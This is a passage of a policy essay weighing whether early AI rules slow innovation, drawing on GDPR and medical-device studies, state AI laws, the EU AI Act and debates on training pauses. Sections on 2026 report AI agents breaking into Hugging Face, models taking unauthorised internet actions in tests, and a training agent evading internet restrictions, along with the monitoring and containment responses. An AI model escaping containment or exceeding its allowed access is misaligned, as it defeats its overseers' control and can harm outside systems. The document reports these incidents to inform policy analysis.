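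The critique is much stronger against the figure for disappearing apps than against the figure for new ones. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. In their survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The law therefore probably caused some of the decline, but without a comparison group nobody can say how much.

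GDPR may also have changed what companies invented. Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2023), in *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation*, used a survey that follows German firms over time to compare firms whose managers said data protection had affected their innovation with similar firms whose managers said it had not. The law had no significant effect on total innovation, but the share of sales from improved products rose by 1.8 percentage points and the share from radically new products fell by 0.9 points. Small and young firms accounted for much of the shift. Blind and colleagues think that reorganising data helped firms improve existing products, while compliance work left less time for new ones.

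The survey covers only the first three years, and the comparison depends on managers correctly judging what affected them. If the shift is real, it could matter more than one would expect from the totals, because a radically new product may take years to show its value. Frey and Presidente found that GDPR increased patenting of technologies for complying with it. The law could therefore appear to have helped innovation when measured by patents but hurt it when measured by apps.

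### Lawsuits and approvals for medical devices

Critics of pre-emptive regulation often prefer to let injured people sue. But in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) studied the market for medical implants and found that the fear of lawsuits can also stop useful products.

In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt after its implants failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic and could afford to pay. Other suppliers saw that they might be sued too. Implants made up only a small part of their sales, so many stopped selling to implant makers. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, excluding jaw and breast implants, where the failures had occurred. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. American firms cut back more than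 foreign ones, which could more easily buy plastic from foreign suppliers. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered four or five years later.

This was an unusual case. Two earlier studies, one of them by the same economists, had found that, on average, greater liability went with more research or patenting, since liability also rewards companies for inventing safer products. Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* found that lawsuits reduced launches of new devices in the affected category but did not reduce patenting, and seemed to make devices safer.

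The implant case is still relevant to AI because a frontier developer, like DuPont, sells a general-purpose input to thousands of businesses, some of them small enough to go bankrupt if they harm somebody. If courts might make the developer pay instead, it could refuse to serve a start-up that wants to use its model for medical diagnosis. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where this might happen. Replacing early rules with lawsuits could therefore still slow innovation.

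Approval rules cause delay more directly. *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first medical device of a new type spends 34% longer (7.2 months) in American regulatory approval than later ones. For a high-risk device, that delay adds at least 7% to the cost of reaching the market. Small firms were less likely to introduce the first device of a type, as one would expect if they could least afford the delay.

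The extra time had little to do with how novel the technology was, and it fell considerably once the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device. A regulator may therefore cause much of the delay by not having decided what it wants to see. AI licensing could cause similar delays, because the first applicants would arrive before officials had settled on tests. A model with new abilities might raise the same problem again.

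*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023) provides the best evidence on what happens when a government removes a permission rule. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of the riskiest devices must run clinical trials, and the whole approval process costs $75 million on average. Makers of moderate-risk devices must show that theirs resembles one already on sale, which costs $24 million on average and takes ten months. Low-risk devices need only a simple registration. The FDA sometimes moves a type of device, such as soft contact lenses, into a lower class.

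Rogers compared these devices with similar ones that stayed in the same risk class. When a type moved from the high-risk to the moderate class, patent filings roughly tripled and the number of first-time entrants rose tenfold. Serious injuries and deaths from defects did not rise significantly. When a type moved from the moderate to the low-risk class, patent filings rose by 40% and procedures using the devices became 25% cheaper. Reports of harm fell, possibly because manufacturers lost the protection from lawsuits that FDA clearance had given them and had to take more care.

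These large effects support the critics' belief that approval keeps out newcomers. But the FDA relaxed its rules only for established devices, using safety records from years of sales. Rogers could not measure what would have happened if nobody had tested the first contact lenses. His results are a good reason to loosen a licence once evidence shows a product is fairly safe, but they don't settle whether to require one at the start.

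### When nobody knows what the rules will be

In an April 2026 Brookings review, *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen conclude that regulation sometimes reduces innovation and sometimes encourages it. GDPR, for example, raised costs and reduced venture funding but also created demand for privacy technology. They found more consistent evidence that uncertainty about what the rules are or how officials will enforce them harms innovation.

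Uncertainty about future rules can delay investment because a company often cannot recover its money if a project fails. Suppose a firm could spend $50 million on a product that a pending law might ban. If the firm will learn in a year whether the product is banned, it may do better to wait, even if a ban is unlikely. A large company can afford lawyers and alternative plans, while a small one may have to give up. Stern's finding that published guidelines shorten approval times fits this explanation.

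The review is a short commentary that draws on fields as distant as nanomedicine and monetary policy. It also repeats the 8% fall in profits from the GDPR working paper, a figure that paper's published version no longer supports. Its conclusion is more about how clearly a government writes its rules than how strict they should be. A permanent ban on frontier training would be clear, but it would stop more innovation than a vague duty to publish a safety plan.

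Attempts to remove rules can also create uncertainty. In late 2025, President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen warn that the order could disrupt innovation by making the rules less certain. Opponents of regulation who want investment to continue have reason to prefer one settled law to years of litigation.

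### Would a frontier laboratory slow down?

In these studies small firms usually suffer most, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of their income. For frontier developers the share is very small. Suppose a developer employed 100 people on compliance at a cost of $1 million each a year. If it spent as much on computing as Anthropic, nearly $10 billion a quarter, the compliance staff would cost about 0.25% as much as its computing. If progress slowed in the same proportion, the developer would lose about a day a year.

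Paperwork is therefore unlikely to slow the frontier much, but waiting for approval could set developers back far more. Open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by six or seven months in hacking ability, according to Epoch AI. If American officials held back a model for the 7.2 extra months that Stern measured, a foreign competitor might publish something as good before the American model went on sale. European device makers face a milder version of this problem, because their patents run while they wait for certification. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes an economic model in which giving makers of the riskiest devices up to three more years of protection would raise development effort by about 13%. That result depends on the model's assumptions, but the same delay would use up more of an AI developer's lead, which is much shorter than a patent.

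A delay also does not necessarily slow the pace of innovation. If every new model spent seven months in review, the public would get each one seven months later, but new models could still arrive as often as before. The pace would fall if the lost income reduced investment, or if laboratories learned less because fewer people were using their latest models. The GDPR studies provide little evidence on this, because that law restricts the use of data and does not make companies wait for approval.

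The app study may apply more to small developers than to OpenAI or Google. If success is hard to predict, a rule that halves the number of attempts will prevent many successes. That is a good reason to keep universities and start-ups outside a licensing system. This reasoning matters less at the frontier, where the cost of training already prevents most attempts.

The GDPR averages also cover hundreds of thousands of firms, so they can't be used to predict what a single company might do. If one of the four or five leading laboratories moved its research abroad or cancelled a model because of a new rule, the effect on the frontier could be large.

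### What opponents predicted for California and New York

California's SB 1047 was the most ambitious American attempt to regulate frontier models before they caused harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, reports that the bill would have placed duties on developers, companies that supply computing power, and auditors. Developers would also have needed a way to shut a model down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry, much of it based on the claim that the bill would stifle innovation. Because the bill never took effect, nobody can check whether it would have done so.

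New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. In the Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?*, the law professor Martin Ebers predicted that the law would do little for safety "while substantially discouraging innovation and open-source development". He objected mainly that it placed every duty on developers and none on the businesses that adapt or use their models. He also objected that developers would have to withhold any model that posed an "unreasonable" risk of critical harm, but the law gave no criteria for deciding what was unreasonable. Reason's *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country* quotes several policy analysts with similar fears. One expected any broad Californian law to become the national standard, and another thought the United States might fall behind China.

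The laws that followed were lighter. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York enacted a softened RAISE Act with similar duties in December 2025. According to CSIS, both states considered making developers hire outside evaluators and then dropped the idea. Illinois has since approved a bill that requires developers to hire them.

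Frontier development has not visibly slowed since January. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's records of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks that autumn, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

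The strongest version of the prediction, that a Californian law would stifle AI across the country, has not come true for SB 53. This doesn't show that licensing is harmless, because SB 53 lets developers release models without permission, whereas SB 1047's opponents feared legal duties that could keep a model off the market. The CSIS comparison also found that the successful state bills largely mirror what companies were already doing, so they required little new work and could hardly have caused a large slowdown.

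Progress might also have been even faster without SB 53, but we can't observe what would have happened without the law. The acceleration probably has technical causes. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of AI ability sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first reasoning models came out in 2024, well before the law. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, possibly because it gives models few attempts and no outside tools. A delay of a day or even a month would be impossible to detect among changes this large.

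Some of the harm that opponents predicted would also not show up in the pace at OpenAI and Google. Ebers was especially worried about open-source developers, who have little contact with their users and cannot easily police them. A useful test would be to count the American groups that publish open-weight models above and below the legal thresholds, before and after the laws take effect.

The American government's export controls of June 2026 might be more informative about licensing. CSIS reports that the controls blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for people who were not American citizens. Researchers could compare software teams that lost access with similar teams that kept it, to estimate how much work the restriction prevented. The result would apply to withholding a finished model from some customers, and a review that applied to everyone might have different effects.

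### Europe's bill, and its moving deadline

The EU's AI Act is broader than any American state law, but the available cost estimate covers only its rules for high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate that compliance costs an extra €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. At the top of that range, a start-up with three such systems could pay about €120,000, which might be a serious expense for a company with ten employees. The estimate does not cover the separate duties on developers of frontier models.

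The EU has postponed most of its high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so nobody has yet measured what they cost in practice. The European Parliament adopted the delay in June as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, and the Council of the EU gave final approval on 29 June, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The package also simplifies duties for smaller organisations and adds restrictions on sexual deepfakes, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

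Frontier developers got no such reprieve. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office could begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as planned. Four months of enforcement is too short to judge the effect on models that take longer than that to plan and train.

But a rule can have effects before its deadline. Frey and Presidente found that profits at technology firms exposed to GDPR were already falling in 2017, the year before it took effect, and Janßen and colleagues found that developers had already begun launching fewer apps. European companies may also have spent money or dropped products in anticipation of the AI Act. Europe's weakness in AI is not good evidence that they did, because its start-ups also have less venture capital and must deal with many national legal systems.

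The postponement may have caused problems of its own. The Council approved it less than five weeks before the original deadline, giving 16 more months to companies that weren't ready, when more careful competitors would already have paid to prepare. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real", because they delayed the demands she objects to without removing them. Companies must now decide whether to prepare for December 2027 or bet on another postponement.

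## Would a pause in training buy safety or only delay?

Most rules for AI developers cause delay as a side effect, but delay is the purpose of a pause in training. A pause is therefore worth having only if people can do something useful with the time. In September 2023, six months after the open letter, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on whether they could. *Pause For Thought* (2023), by the blogger Scott Alexander, summarises the essays. The participants were forecasters, researchers and activists who, by his account, all thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause would involve, whether it could work and whether it would make things better.

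### Five answers from people who feared AI

Alexander sorted the proposals into five groups. One was the "simple pause" in the open letter, under which companies would stop at once for six months. The organisers could not find anyone to defend it. Alexander thought people had signed the letter as a compromise, each wanting something different. Most participants also expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, in which case the pause would have stopped very little.

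Others wanted to save the pause for later. In a "surgical" pause, the leading developers stop training just before AI becomes dangerous, for slightly less time than their rivals need to catch up. If Western laboratories were two years ahead of China, they could stop for almost two years and still be first. One leading laboratory could do this alone. But nobody knows exactly when AI will become dangerous or how large the lead is. An anonymous researcher at a major laboratory argued for conditional pauses, which begin when testers find that a model has reached a dangerous ability. Developers would then not have to guess when to pause, but this works only for abilities that testers know how to measure.

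David Manheim, who studies policy on large-scale risks, wanted a pause until governments had set up a regulator. The regulator would quickly approve small models and new uses of old ones, but would check each frontier model for signs of danger, such as an ability to hack computers or spread copies of itself. Alexander expected such an agency to be far too cautious, but thought that might be acceptable if the alternative was extinction. He compared it to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he credited with preventing both major accidents and new power plants since 1975. He overstated both effects, since a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979 and dozens of plants already planned or under construction opened after 1975.

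Rob Bensinger defended a total stop, which makes sense to someone who thinks an advanced model could deceive its regulator or escape during testing. Governments would ban training above a threshold, track high-performance chips and refuse to export them to countries that did not take part. Alexander thought a stop might last a few decades at most, because better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous models on a laptop.

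The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against any pause and predicted that one would cause ten harms. Among other things, she expected illegal laboratories to rent computing power abroad, less cautious researchers to work, perhaps remotely, for laboratories in countries without a pause, and companies to exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. No government has imposed a pause, so most of these predictions are untested.

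After the debate, Manheim concluded that most of the disagreement was about what would happen rather than about values. People who expected researchers to make AI safe opposed a pause, while many pessimists were open to evidence that a particular system was safe.

### What could people do with the time?

Supporters hoped researchers would use a pause to make progress on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Belrose thought a pause would hold this work back, because researchers need advanced models to experiment on. She thought much of the theory written before such models existed was worse than useless, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Daniel Filan replied that Bostrom got some things right and described roughly the direction later research took.

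Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, now makes a similar argument about timing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says that slowing down in 2023 "made little sense" because that year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong.

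Amodei's company benefited from the lack of a pause in 2023, but the incidents of 2026 support his argument. Nobody could have learned from GPT-4 how a group of AI agents would behave when they broke into another company's systems. The same point weakens Belrose's objection to a pause today. If training larger models were limited, researchers could still study existing ones, which now show many of the behaviours that worry people.

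His comparison also leaves out the other use of the pause, which was to write standards and set up regulators. Officials can do that without a powerful model, but they would have needed much longer than six months, as FLI conceded. California's disclosure law took effect nearly three years after the letter.

A pause long enough for governments to prepare would also have risks. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI there was a greater than 50% chance of catastrophe or severe decline within a century, for instance from engineered diseases. These are one person's guesses, but they explain why someone who fears AI might support a short, well-timed pause and oppose an indefinite one.

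### Rivals and unused computing power

If only some developers pause, the others catch up. Belrose and Alexander worried that the developers who paused would be the ones who cared most about safety. The Future of Life Institute had argued in March 2023 that a six-month pause was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody would win by building a system they could not control.

The reply about timing is weaker now. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are only six or seven months behind the leaders in hacking ability, so a six-month pause by the leaders alone could erase nearly all of their lead. They would lose less of it if the followers depend on copying them, since the followers would then slow down too.

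Alexander also describes a problem called compute overhang. Chips keep improving during a pause in training, so when it ends, companies can immediately train a much larger model than their last one. AI may then advance in one jump instead of several smaller steps. Small steps are safer because researchers can find problems in each model before building the next.

The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. If training compute could keep growing fivefold a year during the pause, the largest possible run would be 2.2 times bigger after six months and 25 times bigger after two years. But much of that growth comes from rising budgets. Cottier and colleagues estimate that training costs grow 2.4-fold a year, so everything else, including better chips, contributes a factor of about two. If companies stopped increasing their budgets during a pause, the largest possible run would grow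 by only about 40% in six months. They might instead keep buying chips to prepare for the restart.

A government could prevent a jump by limiting how much larger the first models after the pause could be. Belrose doubted it would, because countries outside the agreement would be catching up and politicians would be under pressure to lift the pause quickly. Matthew Barnett, another participant, worried instead that the pause might become permanent, as some supposedly temporary bans have, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests. He argued that an indefinite pause would either collapse after a large overhang had built up or need increasingly harsh international pressure to sustain it.

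It is unclear from history whether countries would comply with a pause. Gerald Monroe noted in the discussion that many countries built nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop them. Manheim replied that fewer did so than would have without treaties, and that countries had successfully banned ozone-depleting chemicals. After the exchange, Manheim accepted that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had thought.

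### What biologists halted before Asilomar

FLI's precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. Other genetic research continued.

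Scientists appear to have observed the halt. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them researchers, met for four days at Asilomar in California and agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions that matched the estimated danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside them. They kept a few experiments off limits. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines for the research it funded.

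The halt lasted about seven months, close to the length FLI wanted for an AI pause. Scientists chose it without a government order. But it covered only a few experiments, and its organisers had a meeting to settle specific questions. Most of the people affected were academics who depended on public grants, so a funding agency could later enforce the rules. AI companies have billions of dollars at stake and no common funder. An AI pause would be easier in one respect, because only a few companies can afford a frontier training run, while many biology laboratories could have done the banned experiments without anyone noticing.

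Asilomar suggests that a short pause need not ruin a field. By 1982, American regulators had approved human insulin made by genetically altered bacteria. But Asilomar does not show that a pause prevents disasters, because the dangers the biologists feared have not materialised.

### OpenAI stops twice

No pause followed the 2023 letter, but in August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it to favour what worked. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that July's break-in at Hugging Face had surprised OpenAI's officials.

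Liu Xiaojie's *OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks* (2026), an article in Chinese for the business outlet Yicai, gives other reasons for the pause. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that new models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine test. OpenAI also had signs that Astra, then unreleased, might cross OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking. Some of the work had already resumed when OpenAI announced the pause, but the largest planned training run stayed on hold while staff watched how models behaved in smaller runs.

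OpenAI used the time partly to expand its monitoring. Liu reports that the new system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. It covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which OpenAI's more capable models use tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

About a month after the announcement, another model got past the company's controls when an agent in a training run evaded internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and also stopped letting them use tools. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during this second pause, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to document their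 safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described a full safety case, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal.

The changes after September were more drastic. OpenAI cut off internet access during frontier training, and by November it was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company had found that isolated computing environments were not enough to contain highly capable models. OpenAI can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to its November account of how it manages risk.

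These pauses therefore bought some safety, mostly through better containment and monitoring. There is little sign that OpenAI learned how to train models that would not try to escape. The August pause also shows the weakness of setting a pause's length in advance, since two weeks of work did not prevent a second failure. Both pauses came after something had gone wrong, whereas FLI had wanted a pause as a precaution.

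The two pauses caused only a small delay. They lasted less than four weeks in total, about an eighth of a lead of six or seven months, and did not stop all of OpenAI's work. Sam Altman still expected the next model to arrive soon, though he said the August pause would affect later releases. OpenAI released Astra in September. It had financial reasons to hurry. Liu reports that investors were disappointed with its revenue growth and that its operating loss had reached $12.3 billion in the second quarter.

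Outsiders had no good way to check any of this. Some online commenters Liu quotes asked what evidence would show the safety work was finished. Others suspected that a company could use a safety pause to disguise a disappointing training run. A short pause by one company may be sensible, but competitors have little reason to match it if they cannot tell whether it is real.

### From a pause to a speed limit

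By mid-2026, people inside the laboratories were asking for ways to slow down together. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic urged AI companies, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted governments to gain the ability to slow AI down, whereas the 2023 signatories had wanted laboratories to stop on a particular date.

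In September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that a group of agents as badly behaved as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take control of computers across the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed that each company let in independent evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for alignment research.

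In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He does not call the law outlined in his November essay a pause. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself.

The most specific part of the proposal is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. The company could still use older models for its research, so the rule would delay progress by less than the length of the wait. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster. During a 90-day wait, researchers using the old model would do work that would have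 taken 75 days with the new one, so the company would lose 15 days.

The rule would matter more if AI research became very fast. If each model could build a better one within a week, a 90-day wait would limit this to about four generations a year and give people time to examine each model before it influenced the next. Companies could still try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counted as a much more capable model. This is the kind of loophole Belrose predicted in 2023.

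Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for its own models, which would allow up to 26 generations a year. It also postponed pre-training of its next model, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company moved more staff to security and monitoring and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if safety and security are not good enough by January. This makes the delay more precautionary than OpenAI's pauses, but Anthropic itself decides whether safety and security are good enough to end it.

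### Objections from opposite directions

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's September proposal, although Hassabis thought parts of it needed more work. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was more sceptical. He backed independent evaluators but did not want a handful of organisations to control AI. By December, Amodei had described a possible law in more detail, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture.

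Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition is making AI more dangerous but does not want Amodei to set the pace. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing down. A leading company might well prefer a rule that makes it harder for others to overtake. That is a reason to let a public body decide how long any pause lasts, but it doesn't show that pausing is a bad idea.

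Other critics think Amodei is asking for far too little. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that six generations of models with a 14-day wait before each would delay a catastrophe by 84 days. He assumes that no progress happens during the waits, so the real delay would probably be shorter. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop whether or not its competitors do. Alexander argued against such a stop in November 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised his argument.

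OpenAI also wants a common rule, because a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. According to the AI-assisted summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it wants developers to agree on thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal resembles the conditional pauses debated in 2023, but OpenAI has not specified the threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

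An agreement among American companies would still leave out China. After Amodei's September essay, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, accused American companies of "fearmongering" and said China had no plans to slow down. But White reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party, partly through cyberattacks.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can hold China back in other ways. He wants Congress to pass three bills that would tighten chip controls. His argument is plausible for a wait of 60 to 90 days, but harder to believe for the extra year or two he hopes to gain, which is longer than the American lead over Chinese open-weight models in hacking. To slow down for that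 long and stay ahead, American companies would need much more effective chip controls or an agreement that China has so far shown no interest in making.

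## Do early rules give governments and the public better information?

Outsiders could not properly check what OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 had achieved, because most of the evidence was inside the company. An early rule can bring out such evidence by requiring developers to run tests they would otherwise skip or to disclose what they already know. But it can also give companies a reason to withhold information. California and the European Union now have disclosure laws in force for frontier models, but most of what the public knows about the AI incidents of 2026 came from victims, journalists and the companies' voluntary statements.

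### Tests a company would not choose to run

Drug companies run large clinical trials partly because they cannot sell a drug without them. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation, in which the regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a company may go ahead. The regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the company would need to launch the product, so the company tests more than it would by choice, and it must run the tests in a way the regulator accepts. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable company will soon submit another application and wants to keep the regulator's trust.

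The record after approval suggests that the FDA's ability to get studies from companies depends heavily on its power to refuse approval. The agency often asks for further studies once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of 85 commitments to do such studies for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of them and submitted another 8 for review. Some of the rest may have needed more time, but companies also had less to gain from finishing them once their drugs were approved.

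A licence could therefore produce information that a disclosure law would not, because a law that only requires a developer to summarise its own safety tests yields little if the developer does little testing.

Carpenter and Ezell still doubt that the way drugs are regulated suits frontier AI, at least for now. Results from thousands of patients all concern the same molecule, but an AI model changes whenever someone trains it further or connects it to new tools, so old test results may no longer apply. The businesses that build on a model also affect how dangerous it is, but they often lack the access and expertise to test it thoroughly.

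Drug regulators also know to look for familiar side effects such as liver damage, and a large trial can estimate how often they occur. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for frontier AI, let alone estimates of their probabilities. Testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. Financial regulators did the same before the 2008 crisis, and their stress tests left out a severe enough fall in house prices.

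Regulators may also never see the tests. An AI laboratory can test a model in private and never write up the results, whereas a clinical trial is hard to hide because it involves hospitals, doctors and statisticians outside the company. Banks are much easier to supervise, partly because American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and frontier AI has nothing similar. A developer might also work in secret or move abroad, although the biggest training runs are hard to hide.

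Requiring approval for AI models could still become workable later. American drug regulation developed in stages. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale. Officials began reviewing new drugs before sale in the 1930s, and from 1962 companies also had to prove that their drugs worked. These changes followed crises, but they also relied on better pharmacology and statistics. Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulators could learn in a similar way from registration and reporting rules, which already require them to define what counts as a model and to judge tests. Researchers might also find early warning signs that they can measure in place of the harm itself, as cancer trials measure tumour growth before anyone knows how long patients will live.

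Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this gradual approach could fail if the worst harm comes first and is hard to recover from. If a government takes decades to learn how to license AI, its early lessons may also be about models that nobody uses any more.

### When companies have reasons to mislead

A regulator that cannot run its own tests has to rely on people who understand the technology, and many of them work for companies that sell it. In *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, Callander and Li (2024) use an economic model to show that having more companies to ask can make this problem worse.

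In the model, one established company already sells a product. Someone then invents a new technology, and a regulator must allow or ban it. If the regulator allows it, the established company and its competitors each make their own version, and the best version takes the whole market. The companies know how good every version would be, but the regulator knows only the general odds and worries that even the best version could be poor enough to harm society. Companies can recommend approval or a ban, but they cannot prove they are right.

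If the established company has no competitors, the regulator can trust it. The company gains from the new technology only if the technology is better than the existing product, which is also when society gains.

When an established company has competitors, it recommends approval only if the new technology is better and the company would win the market itself. If a newcomer would win, the established company asks for a ban, however good the newcomer's product is. The newcomer earns nothing under a ban, so it asks for approval even if its product would do harm, and the regulator learns nothing about quality from its recommendation. A regulator that fears harm enough to refuse approval without good evidence therefore ends up following the established company's recommendation.

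Suppose each company's version has a 50% chance of being better than the existing product. The probability that the regulator allows the technology is then (1 − 0.5ⁿ)/n, where n is the number of companies. The numerator is the probability that at least one version is better, and dividing by n accounts for the 1/n chance that the best one belongs to the established company.

| Number of companies | Chance that the best version is an improvement | Chance that the regulator allows it |
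|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 38% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

With ten companies, the technology is almost certain to be worth having, but the regulator blocks it nine times out of ten.

A less fearful regulator might allow the technology unless it learned of a problem. It would then make the opposite mistake, allowing technologies that make things worse. It would learn of a problem only when no company asked for approval, which happens only if the established company would win the market with something worse than it sells now. With five companies, the regulator would stop only one in five of the technologies that make things worse, because in the other four cases a newcomer would win the market and ask for approval.

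Callander and Li give the example of FM radio. In the 1930s RCA, the dominant American radio company, told regulators that FM would interfere with existing AM stations and with television. Nobody could test these claims at the time. The regulators imposed restrictions that delayed FM's spread for well over a decade, and RCA profited from FM when it arrived.

The result depends on companies speaking to the regulator only when they could profit. If at least three companies all agreed to tell the truth, the regulator could spot one that lied, but Callander and Li think companies with nothing to gain would be unlikely to take part. They also assume that companies know how harmful a technology is, whereas AI developers are often surprised by their own models. They exclude technologies for which companies can provide verifiable evidence or regulators can run small experiments.

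The model is of little use for assessing hacking, because Britain's AI Security Institute can put an AI system on a simulated network and watch what it does. It is more useful for dangers that nobody knows how to test for, such as a gradual loss of human control. For these, officials should be equally wary of an established laboratory's warnings about a new approach and a start-up's claims that its own approach is safe.

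Two of their suggested remedies would be awkward for AI. One is to delay competition over the new technology, so that the established company has less reason to hide the technology's benefits. The other is to let the established company take over other companies. Both could help the regulator learn more, but would strengthen the companies that Howard and Andreessen already thought too powerful. A third remedy, more competition in the existing market, avoids that problem.

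A disclosure rule gives a company less reason to mislead, because it can sell its product whatever its report contains. The company may still fear fines, lawsuits or stricter rules later.

### What developers must publish and report

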